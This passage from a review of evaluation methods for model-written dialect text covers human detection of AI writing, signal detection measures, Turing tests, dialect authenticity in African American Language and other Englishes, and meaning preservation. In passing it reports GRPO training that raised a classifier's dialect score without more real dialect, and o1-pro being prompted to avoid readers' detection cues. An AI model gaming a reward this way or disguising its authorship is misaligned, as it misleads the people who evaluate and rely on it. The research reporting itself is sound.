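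Readers can also favour one text as human-written when both were written with AI. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with the help of a chatbot, and warned half of them that detection software would scan the result. Another 251 people, who did not know that all the writers had used AI, compared pairs of these pieces and chose the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece 54 per cent of the time, slightly but significantly more than chance. No answer was correct, so the result doesn't measure detection ability, but something in the texts influenced readers' choices.

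A text can fool readers even if it differs statistically from human writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector, Pangram, made almost no errors on their texts and was largely as accurate on passages of under 50 words. Doan and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished real messages from PersonaFactory's rewritings with 84.6 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was only 75.9 per cent for plain paraphrases, so adding an invented user's style made the text easier for software to recognise.

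### Sensitivity and criterion

The results from Part C of Doan and colleagues' questionnaire, which asked about authorship and readability together, show why the share of texts judged human should be reported separately from raters' accuracy. Ten raters working in eight languages judged 26 of 44 model rewritings to be human, and 29 of 41 real messages from a public chat log. They were right about 18 rewritings and 29 real messages, or 47 of 85 texts (55.3 per cent).

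A reader's accuracy depends on both sensitivity, the ability to tell human and machine texts apart, and the criterion, the tendency to prefer one answer whatever the text. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the two separately. It assumes that every text gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is, and that the reader answers "machine" whenever this impression passes a threshold. The impressions follow one bell curve for human texts and another for machine texts. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the means of the two curves, in standard deviations.

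Two shares are enough to calculate it. The hit rate is the share of machine texts that readers call machine, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that they call machine. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. The criterion c is 0 for a reader with no preference and positive for one who leans towards "human".

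Doan and colleagues' raters had little ability to tell the texts apart and leaned clearly towards "human". Their hit rate was 18 ÷ 44 = 0.41 and their false-alarm rate was 12 ÷ 41 = 0.29. The corresponding z values are −0.23 and −0.55, so d′ is about 0.3 and c about 0.4. A d′ of 0 means that readers can't tell the texts apart, and a reader with a d′ of 2 and no preference for either answer would be right 84 per cent of the time.

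Because the numbers are small, a rough 95 per cent interval for d′ runs from −0.2 to 0.9, so the raters may have had no ability to tell human text from model text, or a moderate one. Doan and colleagues also haven't confirmed the source of each message from the chat log, and some users may have pasted in text from a model.

They gave the same texts to four language models, three times each, and concluded that model judges are "more easily fooled than people" because the models called 83 to 89 per cent of the rewritings human. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. For small samples like these, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating d′, and the table uses the same correction.

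| Judge | Rewritings called machine | Human messages called machine | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 18 of 44 | 12 of 41 | 55.3% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 102 | 2 of 102 | 57.4% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 17 of 102 | 7 of 102 | 54.9% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12 of 102 | 6 of 102 | 52.9% | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 11 of 102 | 10 of 102 | 50.5% | 0.1 | 1.2 |

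Claude was about as accurate as the people but seems to have been considerably more sensitive. It answered "machine" only 19 times, and 17 of those answers were right. Its accuracy was low mostly because it leaned strongly towards "human". The evidence for its higher sensitivity is suggestive at best, since the 102 answers cover only 34 texts of each kind. Claude also received all the texts in one prompt and could compare them, while the other models saw one at a time.

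*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a clearer case, in which four newer commercial models judged short German chat messages. None labelled more than 16 per cent of the AI messages as AI, although two of the models had written them. Their confidence ratings often contained information that their answers did not. Laubrock measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI message gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, and people who judged the messages in a separate experiment scored 0.82. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored between 0.20 and 0.34. A bias towards answering "human" can't explain a score that far below 0.5, so the model must have been detecting real differences between the messages and interpreting them backwards.

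### Why a score needs a human baseline

Raters took 59 per cent of PersonaFactory's rewritings for human writing. Without the human messages for comparison, that figure would be compatible with almost any ability to tell the two apart. If the raters had also called 59 per cent of the human messages human, d′ would be 0. If they had called 99 per cent of them human, d′ would be 2.1, meaning they were good at spotting machine text but hesitant to label it as such.

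A mean on a five-point scale has the same weakness. Suppose a model's texts average 3.5 for human-likeness. Raters who can't tell model texts from human ones and generally assume a human author might give human texts 3.5 as well, while more perceptive raters might give them 4.6. GPT-4's 3.17 for AAL in Deas and colleagues' study is hard to interpret without the 3.66 that genuine AAL received.

The mean scores for human and model texts aren't enough to work out raters' sensitivity, because the same half-point gap indicates lower sensitivity when scores vary more. Researchers can solve this by publishing how many texts of each kind received each score. Readers can then calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at each boundary on the scale, and use these rates to compute the AUC.

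The human-written baseline texts also need to be spread through the whole session, because raters' standard for judging a text human can shift as they work. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judging news texts became more accurate over the first 15 to 20 items. After about 30, they became less accurate and increasingly answered "fake", which the study attributes to fatigue. If raters had seen all the human texts first, this shift would have looked like a difference between human and model texts.

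### How well readers can tell

In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues tested whether readers could tell GPT-3's stories, news articles and recipes from human ones. Readers without training did no better than chance. The team then tried three kinds of brief training: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of human and machine texts. Accuracy rose to about 55 per cent at best, and the improvement was not significant across the three kinds of text. Readers often gave contradictory reasons for their judgements.

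Many later results are similar. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-generated self-presentations with 50 to 52 per cent accuracy. It also cites a study of poetry in which accuracy was 46.6 per cent and readers rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. In *Can Humans Tell?*, news texts written by six models received almost the same average ratings as human texts. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers did slightly better, recognising 57 per cent of AI-generated academic texts and 64 per cent of human ones (a d′ of about 0.5).

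But averages over the general public can hide some very good readers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine freelancers to judge 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four either didn't use language models or never used them for writing. They identified 57 per cent of the machine articles but also labelled 52 per cent of the human ones as machine-written, which is a d′ of about 0.1. The other five, who often wrote or edited with language models, identified 93 per cent of the machine articles and mislabelled only about 4 per cent of the human ones, a d′ of about 3. These five then judged 240 more articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300. For the last batch, the researchers used o1-pro and told it to avoid the clues the readers had listed.

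The four inexperienced freelancers rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, not far below the experts' 4.39, so confidence would have been a poor way to identify the experts.

Five people are too few to show that frequent users in general are this good, especially since the team found one outstanding reader and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. One of the five later identified only 5 of o1-pro's 30 ordinary articles as machine-written, and none of its 30 disguised ones. The articles also ran up to 1,000 words, which gave readers far more clues than the texts in Deas and colleagues' study, which averaged about 16 words. PersonaFactory's raters were AI experts and did little better than chance on short messages, though AI experts may not write with a chatbot every day.

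The result still means that if untrained readers can't tell a model's text from a person's, this is poor evidence that the texts are alike, though it may be enough for a study of how the public will react. Researchers who want to know whether the texts are alike should include some readers with a record of telling such texts apart, and report those readers' scores separately.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers can still tell AI answers from human ones when the models are newer. Each of 3,824 people read a short story about a social situation, followed by a human and an AI answer to a question about it. Some were asked to pick the AI answer, others the human one. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also did the task, each judging answers from its own model generation.

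| Judge and task | d′ with GPT-4's answers | d′ with GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, finding the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People, finding the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The model, finding the AI answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The model, finding the human answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

These figures aren't comparable with PersonaFactory's 0.3, because seeing both texts side by side makes the task easier. In the table, people did clearly worse with the newer model. They also did better when asked to find the AI answer than the human one, although picking either answer also identifies the other. The choice of question can therefore change sensitivity as well as the criterion, and studies that ask different questions may disagree for that reason alone.

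GPT-5 did much better than people, which seems to contradict the poor results of the model judges in the PersonaFactory study. The format may partly explain this. A judge biased towards answering "human" can label every text human when it sees them one at a time, but it has to label one text in each pair AI. Researchers who use models to judge authorship should probably show them pairs.

### Turing tests

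In a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Judges can ask questions, so they have more evidence than raters who see one finished text.

PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports that judges in research by the psychologists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen often took modern models for the human more readily than real people. Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". But judges who reliably choose the model over the person are responding to some difference between the two. Such a result shows that the model is good at convincing judges it is human, and it would give a negative d′, like GPT-4's in the table above.

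The models in that work passed only when the researchers wrote elaborate prompts for them, and the judges were English speakers in the United States. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which is rarer in training data and whose formal and colloquial forms differ widely. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for playing a person and told it to match the length of the human answers. Of 36 Finnish judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided.

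Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because the result did not differ significantly from chance. That standard is easier to meet in a small study than in a large one. The judges' score, right answers minus wrong ones divided by all answers, was 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.33. Judges who were right 65 per cent of the time would score 0.3, so the study can't rule out a useful degree of skill. A stronger test would need a limit set in advance, such as 55 per cent accuracy, and enough judges to show that the true figure lies below it.

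*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. The study used GPT-4 and followed Turing's original instructions as closely as possible, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. Differences in the model, the prompt and the length of the game could all have contributed to the conflicting results, so a claim that a model "passes" means little without those details.

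### The cues readers use

Readers mostly judge authorship by cues, some of which mislead them. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study mentioned vocabulary, such as words that models overuse, in 53 per cent of their explanations, and sentence structure, such as the habit of listing exactly three things, in 36 per cent. They also looked at grammar, originality and whether quotations sounded like real speech. The inexperienced readers treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than models, but models write more grammatically than people.

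Informal language is an especially misleading cue. In the Finnish test, judges who relied on the language of the answers were wrong more often than right, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as proof that a person had written them. The expert whom o1-pro fooled had trusted contractions and slang. This matters for dialect rewriting because models are often told to write informally. A rater who associates informality with people could rate the model's AAL as more human-like than its mainstream English, even if both are equally easy to recognise as machine-written. Comparing the model's texts with human texts in the same variety removes most of this effect. Deas and colleagues' raters show no obvious sign of it, since they rated genuine AAL as slightly less human than the annotators' mainstream versions.

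Useful cues also change from one model to the next. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and that readers rightly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but many readers still used length as a cue. Denser punctuation and fewer typing errors were better clues for GPT-5, and among people looking for the AI answer, frequent chatbot users were more likely to use them. A program using 12 features of the text, including these, could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 per cent accuracy, down from 98.3 per cent for GPT-4.

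Human writing changes too. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) describes how the use of *delve* in major scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500 per cent between 2022 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. Its use fell after researchers and online communities identified it as a sign of AI, while less notorious AI words, such as *significant*, kept becoming more common. In Mezeklieva's own experiment, people took turns editing a news article to make it look more human, each working from the previous person's version. They kept finding changes that they thought helped, but the vocabulary became steadily less varied. Low variety is also common in machine text, so trying to sound human may not make writing easier to recognise as human.

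Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared more than 37,000 language-technology papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Words such as *utilize* and *comprehensive* became more common, while plainer ones such as *use* and *good* became less common. When GPT-3.5 polished passages from the older papers, 20 specialists found the results clearer and more exciting overall. Many recent papers were probably written partly by a model, so they are a doubtful baseline for human writing. Texts from before ChatGPT avoid that problem, but readers may recognise them by their age. For short rewritings, the safest baseline is probably text that people write for the study without AI help, on the same topics and at the same length as the model's.

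## Dialect match: authentic speech, feature counts and caricature

Dialect match is how well a text fits the intended language variety, as judged by a rater who knows that variety. A text can convince every reader that a person wrote it and still be in the wrong dialect. A single question about dialect match can cover at least four properties, and a text can have some of them without the others.

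### What a dialect rating can capture

Two features of AAL grammar show how the properties differ: the dropped copula, or linking form of *to be* ("she at work"), and habitual *be* ("she be at work by eight"). Both features follow rules. Speakers normally drop the copula only where mainstream English allows a contraction. "She's at work" can become "she at work", but "I know where she is" can't become "I know where she". Habitual *be* doesn't normally describe a single moment. Both features are optional, and AAL speakers often say "she's at work" as well.

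The table shows four attempts to put "She is at work right now" into AAL. Each lacks a different property.

| Property | Question for the rater | Attempt that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature presence | Does the text contain features of the variety? | "She is at work right now." |
| Plausibility | Would a speaker of the variety say or write this? | "She be at work right now." |
| Absence of caricature | Is the text free of piled-up stereotypes? | "She at work right now, ya feel me? Ya dig?" |
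| Suitability | Is this the right language for the occasion? | "She at work right now." in a law firm's automatic email |

A program that counts AAL features would credit "She be at work right now" for its unchanged *be*, although the sentence breaks the rule for using that form. It would give no credit to "She is at work right now", which many AAL speakers would write. Caricature piles up stereotyped features of a variety beyond what its speakers use, and it can be fully grammatical. Suitability depends on who is writing to whom, so a sentence that suits a text message may be wrong in an email.

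Deas and colleagues' dialect question and PersonaFactory's style question, which includes the words "without caricature", each produce a single score, so raters have to decide how much weight to give each of these properties. Asking about each property separately can show where the ratings differ.

### Model-written AAL beside real speech

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* comes closest to such a study. Its 228 Black American annotators read the opening of a text and then judged a highlighted continuation. The openings came from transcribed interviews with AAL speakers, from AAL tweets, and from National Public Radio interviews, which represented mainstream English. Each continuation was either the real one or one written by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral, and the annotators didn't know which.

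The researchers named the variety in the prompt and included two to five real examples for the models to imitate. In earlier trials without examples, the models had ignored the instruction, refused, or gone off topic. The results therefore describe models prompted with examples.

Annotators responded to six statements on a five-point scale from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (+2). The statements were that the text

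- continues the opening coherently
- contains features indicative of AAL
- sounds like something a Black American would authentically say
- sounds like something a White American would authentically say
- sounds like someone making fun of how some Black Americans speak
- would offend the annotator if a chatbot said it.

The table gives the means for four of the statements. Each mean is based on about 120 ratings. A model's mean is in bold if it differs significantly from the mean for people's continuations of the same kind of text.

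| Kind of text | Continuation by | Has AAL features | Black American would say it | Makes fun | Would offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | People | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| Interviews | GPT-4o mini | **1.18** | **1.01** | −0.57 | −0.86 |
| Interviews | Llama 3 | **0.86** | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.53 |
| Interviews | Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.85 | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Tweets | People | −0.57 | −0.30 | −0.79 | −0.96 |
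| Tweets | GPT-4o mini | **0.99** | **0.79** | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Tweets | Llama 3 | **0.57** | 0.22 | **0.14** | **−0.07** |
| Tweets | Mixtral | **0.66** | **0.37** | −0.20 | −0.55 |
| Radio (mainstream) | People | −0.55 | 0.15 | −1.47 | −1.48 |

The researchers had expected the models to do badly, but they concluded that Black Americans found the models' AAL as authentic as transcribed speech, and neither mocking nor offensive on average. But they also suggested that if the real speech had the right amount of AAL, some speakers could find the models' larger amount excessive.

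### Authentic or overdone?

The ratings for AAL features don't show which of these two readings is right. Agreement reflects how certain annotators were as well as the degree to which they saw the features, so GPT-4o mini may have scored 1.18 only because its features were easier to notice. The real tweets are also a poor standard of comparison. Annotators gave them almost the same feature score as mainstream radio interviews, which suggests that many of the tweets contained little or no recognisable AAL.

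Ratings of the statement about what a Black American would say don't establish dialect match either. Real radio interviews scored 0.15 and real AAL interviews 0.39, and the difference wasn't significant. This makes sense because many Black Americans speak both varieties, but it means the ratings reflect the imagined speaker more than the dialect.

The ratings for making fun are more useful. For AAL, all six model means are closer than the human means to agreement that the text is making fun, by 0.14 to 0.93 points, and the mean for Llama 3's tweets is on the agreement side of the scale. For mainstream English, the models scored slightly lower than people, so annotators didn't find model text more mocking in general.

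Only the result for Llama 3's tweets was statistically significant. As with the Turing tests, the lack of a significant difference for the other models is weak evidence that they matched people. The researchers applied a strict correction because they ran many tests. The smallest gap between human and model text that counted as significant was 0.60 points, and the gap for Mixtral's tweets was 0.59.

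The six gaps are also weaker evidence that the models overdo AAL than they seem. Three models are compared with each human score, so a human sample that happened to score well would produce three gaps. Annotators also suspected mockery more often in real AAL interviews than in radio interviews (−0.88 and −1.47, a significant difference). Noticeable AAL seems to raise the mockery score even when it is genuine, perhaps because readers have seen so much imitation of it online.

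Overuse of features alone doesn't explain the pattern either. GPT-4o mini had the highest feature scores for both kinds of text, but Llama 3 had the highest scores for making fun. The choice of features and the content of the text must matter as well as the number of features.

Three continuations received the strongest possible disapproval from an annotator. In one of them, Mixtral wrote "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?" and later spelled *was* as *wuz* and *what* as *whut*. Most Americans pronounce *was* as *wuz*, so the spelling conveys no dialect and only makes the speaker look uneducated. An annotator strongly agreed that the passage made fun of Black speech.

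A Llama 3 passage with few respellings received the same rating. Its subject was a school, but the invented speaker talked about tough neighbourhoods, struggle and building an empire, adding "you feel me?", "you know what I'm saying?" and "you hear me?". Much of the stereotype was in the content, so counting grammatical features would miss it.

GPT-4o mini's passage about the same school included "they be lookin' out for the kids", which correctly uses habitual *be* for something the teachers do regularly. An annotator still strongly agreed that the passage would be offensive from a chatbot. The annotator may have objected to a machine using AAL at all, which is a question of suitability.

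The evidence suggests that, with good examples, these models usually produced AAL that annotators recognised and didn't find mocking, but that Llama 3's tweets overdid the dialect. The other models may have done so to a lesser degree. The share of passages that annotators marked +1 or +2 for making fun would be a better measure of this than the mean, since a mean of −0.57 is possible even if a sizeable minority of the passages were offensive caricatures.

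### How much dialect a model should write

Speakers may not want a model to use every feature they use themselves. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the features speakers use from those they want a model to use, for nine national varieties of English. It started from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database in which linguists have recorded 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties. Earlier systems had generated dialect by applying these features to mainstream text.

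Native annotators, many of them linguists, rated how common each feature was in their own variety and marked whether a model should use it. Depending on the variety, they rejected up to 90 per cent of the eWAVE features for model output. For example, they all agreed that people commonly say *like* as a filler ("I am, like, really tired") but that a model shouldn't use it this way.

Oh and colleagues then made a heavy version of each text, with the features that users might produce, and a light one, with only the approved features. In one Australian example, the heavy version has *youse* for the plural *you* and several uses of *like*. The light version drops these but keeps *car parks*, *travellers* and *service stations*. Native speakers of six varieties compared 100 pairs per variety and chose the reply that an assistant should give. On average, they preferred the light version in 80.65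 per cent of pairs and the heavy one in 4.23 per cent. Speakers of Irish English preferred the light version in 99 per cent of pairs, but speakers of Indian English preferred it in only 53 per cent and saw no clear difference in 41 per cent.

So a text with fewer dialect features can be the better match if the question is about an assistant's reply. But the 90 per cent figure needs caution, because the instructions told annotators that models should respond "in a grammatically correct manner" and described some everyday usage as not necessarily "proper". An annotator who reads this may reject a feature as non-standard even if they would welcome it from a chatbot. The result therefore partly reflects the researchers' idea of how an assistant should speak.

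The best-known result has a similar limit because the comparison included no human text. Native speakers preferred the new system's text in 98.8 per cent of comparisons with Trans-EnV, an earlier generator that applies eWAVE features. Trans-EnV's Irish sample includes "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators called archaic, and raters had instructions to "prefer the option that is less bad" if both texts were bad. The win rate shows that the new system is much better than Trans-EnV, but not that its output is authentic.

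For assistant replies, raters also read that a model generally shouldn't use non-standard constructions. This guidance favoured the system that used fewer of them. The comparison of user messages is fairer because the instructions called for everyday speech, including forms that aren't "proper". In that comparison, raters still preferred the new system almost every time.

None of the nine varieties was AAL, but *My LLM might Mimic AAE* includes a survey of 104 Black Americans on when they would want a model to use it. They could choose always mainstream English, always AAL, automatic matching of the user's own language, a setting they could change, or no preference. They leaned towards mainstream English for email and were more open to automatic matching for text messages. Across the scenarios, many wanted a setting they could change. Raters can't take these preferences into account if they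 don't know the occasion for a passage, so a question about suitability has to name it.

### Feature counts and model judges

Researchers who train a model to write dialect need a score that a program can calculate thousands of times, and the obvious choice is a count of dialect features. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a score matches human judgement. They trained models to write Indian, Northern British and Australian English, then asked two native or near-native speakers of each variety to compare pairs of answers and choose the one that sounded more dialectal. The answers responded to 25 casual prompts, such as one about a good comfort meal after a rough day. The researchers also had Phi-4, a language model, judge the same pairs, once without a list of features and once with eWAVE's list for the variety.

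The first three rows below compare a dialect-trained model with an ordinary one. The last three compare a model trained for one variety with one trained for dialect more broadly. The figures show how often each judge chose the more specialised model, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Variety | People | Phi-4 without list | Phi-4 with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect-trained or ordinary | Indian | 84% | 71% | 96% |
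| Dialect-trained or ordinary | Northern British | 87% | 32% | 60% |
| Dialect-trained or ordinary | Australian | 48% | 43% | 81% |
| One variety or broad | Indian | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| One variety or broad | Northern British | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| One variety or broad | Australian | 34% | 100% | 100% |

Human raters noticed a clear gain for Indian and Northern British English but none for Australian English. Without the feature list, Phi-4's ratings did not show the Northern British gain. With the list, they moved closer to the human ratings for Northern British English but further from them for Australian English. The list apparently helped Phi-4 find features but not judge whether they made the answer sound Australian.

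The Australian texts may have contained few dialect features for raters to notice. In a separate count across three families of models, Painter and colleagues found a recognisable marker, such as *arvo* for "afternoon", in only 3.3 per cent of answers meant to be Australian, compared with 10.0 per cent for Northern British English and 37.7 per cent for Indian English. These are minimum figures, because the program looked only for features it could identify with confidence. The two Australian raters also agreed barely more than chance would predict, so their scores are weak evidence either way.

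The study also tested a training method, GRPO, that rewarded the model mainly for features a classifier detected in its answers, with a smaller reward for keeping the meaning. GRPO achieved the highest classifier score of the methods compared. But when people or Phi-4 had to choose the most dialectal of three answers, it did not come first for any of the three varieties.

The separate count of dialect markers suggests that GRPO had not overdone the dialect. For the Llama model that people judged, GRPO's answers had 1.24 markers per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 1.77 for the method that raters preferred for Indian and Northern British English. For another model, Qwen, the rate was 2.34 before GRPO, the last stage of training, and 0.87 after it. GRPO seems to have trained the models to write text that raised the classifier's score without containing more recognisable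 dialect.

Painter and colleagues give another reason for the mismatch. eWAVE records which features occur in a variety, but it wasn't designed to record which ones make people recognise it. Some features occur in many varieties, and others make readers think of a different variety, so a text can contain several genuine Australian features and still not sound Australian.

### Natural, fluent and authentic

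Ratings of naturalness or fluency can't replace a rating of authenticity, because a sentence can be natural but in the wrong variety. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) built a set of 8,270 harmful requests for testing the safety of Arabic language models. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash translate each one from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, into five regional varieties. Native speakers checked 120 of the Egyptian translations, using separate criteria for naturalness, dialect authenticity, grammar, meaning and harmful intent.

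Separate scores can identify different faults. A translation that slips into good Syrian Arabic can be natural without being authentically Egyptian. One that uses Egyptian words but follows the formal original too closely may be recognisably Egyptian but stiff. The audit covered only Egyptian, so it gives no evidence about the quality of the Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese or Moroccan translations.

In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate test questions into AAL and Indian, Jamaican, Chicano and Colloquial Singaporean English. Native speakers rated 120 randomly sampled translations from 1 to 7 for faithfulness to the original meaning, fluency and formality. The averages ranged from 6.02, for the formality of the Singaporean texts, to 6.62, for the fluency of the Indian ones. Gupta and colleagues took the ratings as confirmation that the translations were linguistically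 authentic, although they didn't ask about authenticity directly.

The three questions don't establish that. A translation into ordinary mainstream English could keep the meaning, read fluently and have the right formality, and so score 7 on all three. Gupta and colleagues removed translations that were nearly identical to the original, but a text can differ from mainstream English without being AAL. Raters might also have given lower fluency scores to text that sounded wrong in their variety, so the scores may partly reflect dialect match. We can't tell how much, and all three averages for AAL were 6.28, which provides no evidence that raters treated the questions differently. A fourth question, asking whether raters would expect to hear the text from speakers of the variety, would have tested the claim directly.

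### Why real speech need not score highest

In Deas and colleagues' study, genuine AAL scored 4.00 out of 5 for dialect match, while the annotators' mainstream English scored 4.99. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, real AAL interviews scored only slightly above neutral for AAL features. Neither AAL result means that the speakers used their own dialect poorly.

Many stretches of real speech offer no opportunity to use a distinctive dialect feature. For example, "I went there yesterday" has no copula to drop and describes no habit. Most of the real conversational turns that De Timmerman and colleagues studied had none of the features they looked for. Someone talking about a school has no reason to add such features, but an instruction to write AAL may lead a model to include one in every passage, so the comparison is partly between ordinary speech and a demonstration of the dialect.

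The condition of a text can also affect its ratings. The interview transcripts contained notes on things like laughter, which may have made real speech seem awkward. In Deas and colleagues' data, an annotator rewrote an AAL sentence in mainstream English as "Mam is always buying groceries like they are preparing for a nuclear winter". This version scored 2.0 for dialect match, while GPT-3's, which began "Mom always buys groceries", scored 5.0. *Mam* is hardly mainstream American usage, and a single slip like this can lower a human text's score by several points.

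A developer who maximises a dialect score may therefore make a model exaggerate the dialect. A better target is the distribution of scores for real texts. If raters find clear AAL features in a third of real messages, a model that uses them in every message is a poor match, even if each message is plausible. Raters who see one text at a time can't notice this, so researchers need to compare whole sets of human and model texts. The human texts should also come from people doing a similar task. To evaluate rewriting, for example, AAL speakers could rewrite the same mainstream texts as the model.

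### Who can judge a variety

Linguists and ordinary speakers know different things about a dialect. Linguists can say which features it has, what rules they follow and where people use them, but written descriptions go out of date. When Oh and colleagues asked their native annotators to rate the features in the eWAVE database, the new ratings of what people say matched the database for only 34 per cent of features. Speakers can hear that a phrase is old-fashioned or slightly wrong without being able to explain why, but they may also reject a genuine feature because nobody in their town uses it.

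This second problem is serious for AAL, which varies by region, age and situation. The interviews in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* come from a collection that covers Washington, Detroit, New York and smaller places in North Carolina and Georgia. Its speakers were born between 1888 and 2005, and some of the recordings date from 1968. A young annotator from Atlanta could sincerely doubt that anyone would say something a Washington speaker said in 1968. A low score from that annotator would reflect their distance from the speaker in time and place, and a model that imitates the annotator's generation might score higher than the real speaker.

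Oh and colleagues took two precautions against such narrow judgements. They told annotators to consider general usage in their country, not only their own habits. For five varieties, they also recruited three annotators each, from varied backgrounds where possible. The Nigerian annotators, for example, were Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. In 82.1 per cent of cases, all three annotators agreed on whether a feature existed in their variety. For four other varieties, including Australian and British English, a single specialist decided, so the results could not show any disagreement between speakers.

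People who don't know a variety well can still judge whether a text is readable. To judge whether it is plausible, they probably have to rely on films, songs and social media, where caricature is most common. They might therefore give high ratings to features that speakers find insulting. Speakers of the variety from another region may recognise mockery at once but be less able to judge local vocabulary.

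Not all African Americans speak AAL, so recruiting raters by ethnicity does not ensure that they know the variety. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* recruited Black Americans who said they were familiar with it, and survey participants rated their own understanding anywhere from basic awareness to expert. Someone with only a basic awareness can say whether a chatbot's AAL would offend them and has a legitimate opinion on when a model should use it, but may not know whether "she be at work right now" is grammatical.

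Researchers can test raters' knowledge of the target variety by mixing in real texts from that variety and from others, along with a few sentences that break its rules. Raters who can't tell these apart shouldn't judge how authentic a model sounds, though their answers may still help show how the wider public reacts. The dialect of the real texts must be beyond doubt. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, annotators gave real AAL interviews a significantly higher feature score than radio interviews, so as a group they could tell the two apart. Their scores for the tweets and the radio interviews did not differ significantly. Without an independent count of the AAL features in those tweets, it is unclear whether the annotators missed them or the tweets contained very few.

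## Meaning and tone: what a rewriting must keep

A rewritten text can match the intended dialect without keeping the original meaning. In one example from Deas and colleagues' study, ChatGPT translated a rambling remark about violence and social media into AAL. Its version began "Da numba one top thang be causin' errythang, ya feel me?" and received 5 out of 5 for dialect match but only 1 for meaning.

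### What meaning preservation covers

Meaning preservation is how fully a rewriting conveys what the source text says, regardless of fluency. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) tell raters that two copies of "One two three apples oranges green" deserve the top score because they match. The team was testing translations of social media posts, and a faithful translation of a garbled post may well be garbled too.

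A rewriting preserves meaning by keeping the source's claims, whether or not they are true. If the source gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a rewriting that changes this to Canberra is more accurate but less faithful.

Shared words are also a poor guide to meaning. Another pair from Licht and colleagues' instructions, "James voted for Biden" and "Biden voted for James", uses the same words to describe different events.

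### Omissions, additions and changes

A rewriting can lose meaning when it omits, adds or changes something. The models in Deas and colleagues' study did all three when they turned AAL into mainstream English.

| Fault | AAL source | Model's version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "now they sayin' juice left some heads cracked." | GPT-4: "Now they are saying that Juice injured some people." | The injuries could be anywhere on the body |
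| Addition | "been wilding since a juvi, she was a good girl." | ChatGPT: "… but she was a well-behaved girl." | *But* adds a contrast that the speaker left unstated |
| Change | "that shit be crazy, they 'posed to protect us." | Flan-T5: "That's crazy, they're trying to protect us." | A broken duty becomes an honest effort |

ChatGPT also misread the AAL grammar of the second source text. AAL speakers can use *been* to place something in the distant past. The annotator wrote "I was wild since I was a juvenile", while ChatGPT wrote "I have been behaving recklessly since my time in juvenile detention". Deas and colleagues count ChatGPT's version as an error because it treats the AAL *been* as the mainstream *have been*. It is harder to judge whether "juvenile detention" is wrong, because *juvi* can mean either a young person or the institution, and the ten-word text is too short to show which.

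Readers can also misread a phrase that the model left unchanged. One source text ends "he faded", which the annotator rewrote as "he's high" but Flan-T5 kept. A rater who speaks AAL may find nothing missing, but someone who knows only mainstream English could think the man had grown tired or disappeared. Raters therefore need to know whose understanding they are judging. For a rewriting into mainstream English, they should read the result as a person who knows no AAL would.

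A single score combines all these faults. GPT-4's mean of 3.96 for meaning in mainstream English could come from many small omissions or from a few sentences that mean the opposite of the original. The difference matters to developers because a clearer instruction might fix omissions but can't fix misreadings of *been*.

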